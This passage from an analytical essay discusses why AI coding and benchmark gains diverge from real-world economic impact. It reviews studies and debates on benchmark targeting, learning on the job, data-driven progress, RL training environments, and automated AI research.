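The same study also provides evidence that better models increase output in real work. Autocomplete tools, which suggest code as a developer types, raised commits by about 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the total rise to 140%, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180%. The estimated effects also followed the timing of major model launches. The tools around the models improved too, so the gains are not all due to the models. Still, a prediction from rising coding scores that developers would get more done would have been correct.

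In early 2025, when the best models could solve 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified, METR found that AI tools made experienced open-source developers about 20% slower. METR began a new experiment that August, but its results are unreliable because many more developers than before declined to take part if they might have to work without AI (METR, 2026). Their absence probably makes the tools look less helpful than they are. Developers evidently valued the tools far more than a 20% slowdown would justify, although their refusals don't measure how much the tools help.

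Higher general capability also came with better results on freelance work. GPT-5.5 scored 158.7 on Epoch AI's capability index and 6.3% on the Remote Labor Index, while Fable 5 scored 162.5 and 15.8%. Brand and Burnham expect models that improve on benchmarks of professional work to become more useful too, mainly as assistants on separate tasks.

### Three explanations for the gap

One explanation is that laboratories train too close to the benchmarks. If so, a model should do worse on similar work that no laboratory has targeted. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index fit this explanation. The 220 GDPval tasks that experts grade are public, and NVIDIA built a specialist for that type of task, while the Remote Labor Index keeps 230 of its 240 projects private. But the two benchmarks also test different work, so comparing them cannot show how much targeting contributed. A better test would use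 new GDPval-style tasks from occupations that GDPval does not cover.

METR's review is not evidence of memorisation, because the maintainers judged the same patches that had passed the tests, and they should have accepted any that reproduced the official fix from memory. Lenient graders in training could still have contributed to the gap, but these studies could not test this without access to the training data.

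The findings better support a second explanation, that benchmarks measure only part of a job. The maintainers looked for qualities that the tests don't measure. Kirgis and colleagues' agents managed the engineering, which benchmarks often test, but failed at judging whether a result was good enough, which benchmarks seldom test. Among the GitHub developers, AI sped up writing code much more than releasing it. This explanation could hold even if there were no flaw in how laboratories train, though they may neglect the other parts of a job because benchmarks don't measure them.

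The third is slow adoption. *Agentic Much* (2026) estimates that 22% to 29% of 128,018 GitHub projects had adopted coding agents by February 2026. At He and colleagues' company, output rose by only about 12% when a developer started using AI, but doubled after about nine months. Slow adoption could therefore partly explain Sutskever's puzzle about high scores and a small economic effect. It cannot explain the rejected patches, freelance projects or research papers, because researchers ran those models directly and no organisation had to change how it worked.

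The company's data also cannot fully separate developers learning to use AI from improvements in AI. Three new models came out while its developers were gaining experience. When the team tested for a jump after a made-up release date in August 2025, it found one as large as the jumps after the real releases.

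## Can general capability be built by adding one skill after another?

Training a model on one skill only partly improves its others, so a laboratory that wants a model to do most jobs may have to train it on thousands of skills. Researchers disagree about whether this could ever produce general capability, or whether having to do it shows that the models lack something more basic.

### Learning on the job

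The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) makes the sceptical case in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. Laboratories pay a supply chain of companies to teach models skills such as using web browsers or building financial models in Excel. Patel argues that this training is pointless if models will soon learn such skills on the job, as people do, and that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is not close if they won't. By AGI he means a system that could completely automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs.

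The first half of the argument is too strong. Even if human-like learners were two years away, Excel training could pay for itself before then. It may also be more efficient to teach a skill once than to have every copy of a model learn it separately, which Patel accepts for common tools such as browsers. He also treats the spending as evidence of what laboratories believe, since automating AI research doesn't require a model that can make PowerPoint slides. But a laboratory that was unsure when better learners would arrive would buy the same tasks.

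Patel describes a dinner where a biologist said her work involved judging whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that this was a textbook problem and that his field could easily train a model for it. Patel thinks this misses the point, because the next laboratory prepares its slides differently and would need its own training run. Most jobs involve many such judgements, which change from day to day, and people are valuable partly because nobody has to build a training pipeline for each judgement.

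A model might avoid the extra training run if it could learn from a few labelled slides in its prompt. One commenter under Patel's essay suggests that training in enough varied environments could teach a model the general ability to work out a new situation and take notes on it. Patel expects partial progress soon but thinks human-level learning on the job may take another five to ten years. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports more optimism at Anthropic, where chief executive Dario Amodei said in August 2025 that the problem may be easier than it seems, and researcher Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026.

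### Two programming students

In his interview with Patel, Sutskever compares two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours, solves every available problem and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Patel agrees that the second student will probably have the better career. Sutskever says models are like the first student, only more so, because laboratories collect every competition problem they can find and then generate variations.

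The comparison shows how a high score can mislead, but not that models learn worse than people, because the first student is also a person. Sutskever argues separately that they do. Evolution might explain why a teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours, since it has given people excellent vision and control of movement. But people also learn mathematics and programming well, and these are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them. He infers that people have a better general method of learning than models.

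He thinks part of that method is a reliable internal sense of how well one is doing, which lets the teenager correct mistakes without a grader. He says he has ideas about how to give machines something similar but cannot discuss them. He also concedes that neurons may do more computation than researchers assume, which would make human learning harder to copy.

Patel sees two responses to poor generalisation. A laboratory can add more kinds of environment, or look for a method that helps models learn more from each one. Sutskever favours the second. The transfer experiments partly support both, since models trained on mathematics could barely solve logic puzzles, but models trained in more environments did better in unfamiliar ones.

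### How much progress comes from data?

Forecasters often divide AI progress into greater computing power and "algorithmic progress", which covers everything else. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that much of the second category is better data, meaning data closer to the tasks that people care about and measure. His example is Alibaba's Qwen3, which he says has almost the same design and training set-up as Meta's much weaker Llama 2. Qwen3's data included large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. He writes that Llama 2 would probably still do better on obscure forum posts from 2008, but that nobody tests this.

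Millidge offers no detailed evidence, but he proposes training old and new model designs on old and new data, with the same compute, to see where the gains come from. Patel's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* describes a small experiment of this kind, with seven public model recipes and seven public datasets from 2019 to 2025. Moving from the oldest dataset to the newest cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, while moving from the oldest recipe to the newest cut it by a factor of 3.7.

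The division is less clear than these figures suggest. If the gains from the newest recipe and the newest data multiplied, using both would cut compute by a factor of about 44. Patel's team measured a combined gain of 1.57 times a year, or about 15 times over six years, so adding the newest recipe to the newest data helped little.

The result also depends on the test, which averages scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly of multiple-choice questions. The Pile, a varied dataset with scientific papers, computer code and legal opinions, did worse than an older collection of web pages linked from Reddit. Patel's team thinks most of the Pile's specialist material doesn't help with those questions, and expects a coding benchmark to give very different numbers. This fits Millidge's view that "better" data partly means data more like the test.

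The result is also not a good guide to the largest models. DeepSeek used about 60,000 times as much compute for the RL stage of R1 alone as Patel's team used for its largest runs. MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes most of the past decade's gains in pre-training efficiency to innovations that help more as compute grows. Tests on small models would largely miss the benefits of these innovations.

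Millidge doubts that better data alone will lead to AGI. He compares current training to the expert systems of the 1980s, in which programmers wrote down specialists' rules by hand. Models need so many expert examples that he suspects they lack a "critical core of learning", and this moved him slightly towards expecting AGI later. Others accept his account of the data but say that gains made this way still count as progress.

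### A pipeline for missing skills

In a forum reply to Millidge, one commenter says AI companies run a pipeline in which they find valuable skills that models lack, build training tasks for those skills and include the tasks in the next large training run. The commenter thinks this might automate most jobs within about a decade, even if models still learned much less efficiently than people.

The writer also suggests that the process could reach a kind of "escape velocity". If each trained skill helps a little with the others, later skills need less training, until models can learn new tasks from a few examples. This depends heavily on the amount of transfer. Suppose there are 1,000 skills, and each training project closes a fraction *t* of the remaining gap in every skill it did not target. After *n* projects, the share of the gap left in an untargeted skill is

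(1 − *t*)^*n*

Half the gap closes after 69 projects if *t* is 1%, and after 693 if *t* is 0.1%. By the 693rd project, the laboratory has trained most of the skills directly. Real transfer is less regular, being strong between some skills and absent or negative between others. But a small difference in average transfer could still determine whether the pipeline speeds up or has to fill nearly every gap separately.

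Mechanize, the company that sells software-engineering environments, expects the pipeline to speed up. In *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) compare RL today with language models before GPT-3, when developers fine-tuned a model for each task. GPT-3 was trained on so much varied text that it could attempt many new tasks after seeing a few examples. They expect RL training across thousands of varied environments to produce a similar ability.

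Barnett and colleagues measure the training required by how long a person would take to do the same tasks. DeepSeek trained R1 on about 600,000 mathematics problems, which at five minutes each would take a person about six years without a break. With 1,000 times as much compute, used in the same way, the tasks would take a person about 6,000 years. They round this up to 10,000 years, roughly the effort that went into a product such as Windows Server 2008.

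Buying that much work would be expensive but possible. Ten thousand years is about 88 million hours, or 8.8 million tasks of ten hours each. At the usual price of $200 to $2,000 each, these tasks would cost between $1.8 billion and $17.5 billion. To avoid having people invent so many tasks, Barnett and colleagues propose "replication training". In this method, a model rebuilds existing software from a detailed specification, and a program compares its behaviour with the original's.

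GPT-3 is an imperfect precedent, because the web already contained writing about almost everything, while replication training covers only software. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that good tests would take a lot of engineering, and they doubt that the method would produce competent managers or automate all work. Training DeepSeek's V3.2 in invented environments improved its use of unfamiliar tools, which offers some support for their main idea, but the improvement is much less than they predict.

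Mechanize profits if laboratories believe they need many more environments. Its website lists Patel and Sholto Douglas among its investors, so Patel's essay questions the long-term value of a product he has invested in. *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup* (Dina, 2026) relays a Business Insider report that Google was discussing a deal with Mechanize worth more than $1.5 billion. In September 2026, Google completed a deal to hire the company's talent, according to Sina's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026), which says Google wanted to catch up in coding. The deal suggests that Google values Mechanize's coding expertise, but it provides little evidence about whether coding environments produce general skill.

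### Will better environments speed up progress?

Some people who expect rapid progress argue that laboratories have so far used poor environments, and that models will leap ahead once they train in good ones. Greenblatt disagrees because he thinks better environments already drove a substantial part of the progress in late 2024 and 2025. He expects further improvements to help keep progress on its current trend, as many earlier advances did, even though each looked exceptional to the people working on it. He counts perhaps two advances in about 20 years that clearly broke the trend, so he doesn't rule out a third.

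He answers several objections. If laboratories have only recently put serious effort into environments, they took that effort from other work that was probably almost as useful. If they have been mishandling their largest training runs, fixing the mistakes might be worth at most a fourfold increase in compute, or about half a year of progress. AI systems could build their own environments, but he expects this to develop gradually. That fits Mechanize's account of its own work, in which engineers mostly prompt coding agents and AI already automates part of task creation.

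Commenters raised further objections. One doubted that a trend can already account for future improvements, because laboratories lack the people and capacity to test every promising idea. Another noted that Anthropic took about a year and a half to catch up with OpenAI's chatbots, so laboratories might not do the new kind of RL well until 2026 or 2027. A third predicted that models would suddenly get much better at using computers once someone assembled a huge set of graphical tasks, such as 150,000 video games with a record of whether the model won.

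Progress since around September 2025, when Greenblatt was writing, mostly supports his view. Epoch AI's index has stayed close to its straight-line trend. The sudden rise on ARC-AGI-3 is consistent with his view, which is about overall progress and allows for jumps in individual skills.

The evidence from METR's measure is less clear. Greenblatt wrote that, by a simple extrapolation, AI would complete half of month-long software tasks within three years. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the length of task that GPT-5 completes half the time at 214 minutes. Going from that to a working month, about 167 hours, in three years takes about 5.5 doublings, or one every six to seven months. In May 2026 METR reported at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, evaluated that March. That is at least two doublings in about seven months, roughly twice as fast as the extrapolation.

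It is not clearly faster than the recent trend, though, because METR estimated in January that the figure had doubled every 89 days since 2024. Commenters had warned Greenblatt about this measure, which covered a short period and gave different forecasts depending on the trend's starting date. METR also considers results above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

Even a perfectly steady trend would not show how much environments contribute to it. The trend could stay steady because laboratories are buying better tasks just as gains from other sources run out, or because the tasks matter less than Greenblatt believes.

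### AI research as one more skill

If laboratories can automate AI research, they may not need to add the other skills themselves, because automated researchers could find a better way to learn. Patel finds this very implausible because he doubts that systems without a child's basic ability to learn could solve a problem people have worked on for most of a century. A commenter replies that the systems would only have to speed up ordinary research. If learning on the job is 5 to 15 years away at the current pace, a fivefold speed-up would cut that to one to three years. Patel's objection does not rule this out, because a system can run and analyse many experiments without learning as efficiently as a child.

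Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that automating AI research would not quickly make models superhuman in every field. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. Reed reasons that models become good at what they practise, and that AI companies lack practice data for most tasks, though he admits the second premise is partly a guess. For example, the web has plenty of advice about raising money from investors but few step-by-step records of anyone doing it. He compares current training for most work to teaching a chess program from commentary instead of games. Coding is an exception because the work itself is text.

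More efficient learning would not solve this, because even a learner that needs 1,000 times less data can't learn from data that doesn't exist. Reed doubts that simulation can fill the gap, since researchers have to understand a task before they can simulate it or judge success. Some of the information also doesn't exist until customers, voters or opponents act. For example, Reed plans for weeks before a 12-hour board game, but his strategy fails within minutes of playing against real people. Automated researchers would have the same trouble choosing between methods of learning on the job, because they would need real problems to test those methods on.

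The second premise is too strong if it means that companies must deploy a model before it can practise. Mercor's lawyers built legal tasks from their own experience, and laboratories could pay people in other fields to do the same. Reed acknowledges that a laboratory could recreate parts of the economy, but expects this to be slow and expensive. One reader replied that companies will deploy models first in industries where it is easy, and that data from those industries may improve the models' general ability. This would shorten the delay but not remove it.

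By Reed's criteria, AI research is one of the easier skills to target. Most of it is code and text, many experiments end in a score, and the laboratories own detailed records of how their staff work. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February. The same month, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* announced an "automated research intern" that carries out well-defined tasks of a few days under human direction. According to Help Net Security, people still had to intervene in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks it completed successfully.

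Both companies measured their own systems, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. An outside test by Kirgis and colleagues was less favourable. The agents did the engineering but failed at much of the scientific judgement. Even if the companies' figures are accurate, they concern a skill both companies are working hard to automate, so they don't contradict Reed's claim, which is about other fields.

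Automated researchers could still speed up the pipeline. In Patel's article on pre-training data, Greenblatt remarks that many past dataset improvements look like something automated researchers could find by running ablations. They would help most with skills that already have a good benchmark. For skills without one, someone would first have to work out what good performance looks like, which is the difficulty Reed describes.

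### Skills nobody has targeted

These positions lead to different predictions about skills that no laboratory has trained for. Some predictions in the table are inferences, because not all the writers addressed the question directly.

| Position | Prediction for an untargeted skill | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Patel | Stays unreliable, especially when it depends on one workplace | Models soon master such tasks from a little feedback |
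| Sutskever | Lags far behind trained skills until researchers find a better way to learn | Ordinary RL raises trained and untrained skills about equally |
| Millidge | Improves little, and may get worse | New model designs bring broad gains even with old data |
| The forum reply | Improves slowly, then faster as training covers more skills | Transfer stays low however many skills laboratories add |
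| Mechanize | Needs only a few examples after RL in thousands of varied environments | Such training helps only with similar software tasks |
| Reed | Stays weak until people use models for that work, even after AI research is automated | Automated researchers produce the skill without new practice data |

Greenblatt's argument makes no prediction about any single skill, because it concerns the overall rate of progress.

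Robotics provides a partial test. Patel argues that if models learned like people, robotics would be largely solved, because a person can learn to operate today's robots by remote control with very little practice. Instead, companies have to collect data in a thousand homes to teach a robot to fold laundry. Clark (2026) reports results in *Import AI 466* that point to a less laborious route. Anthropic attributes robotics gains in its Project Fetch to "much more general scaling". The robotics company Sunday says it trains a large model first, then improves it incrementally using a small amount of its own data, and that the gains in reliability carry over to homes the robot has not seen.

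Both companies are describing their own work, and Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic. Sunday's robot also received a little targeted training. If the claim is right, it supports the forum reply over Patel's view, because a larger and more broadly trained model needed less practice for a new skill.

One reader of Patel's essay proposed a more direct test, checking whether models trained in more environments pick up new tasks faster without further training. A laboratory could train copies of one model in 100, 1,000 and 10,000 environments, then count how many examples each copy needs to learn an unfamiliar job. Mechanize's argument implies that copies trained in more environments should need far fewer examples, even for jobs unlike the training tasks. If Reed is right, they should need fewer for unfamiliar software but almost as many for raising money from investors.
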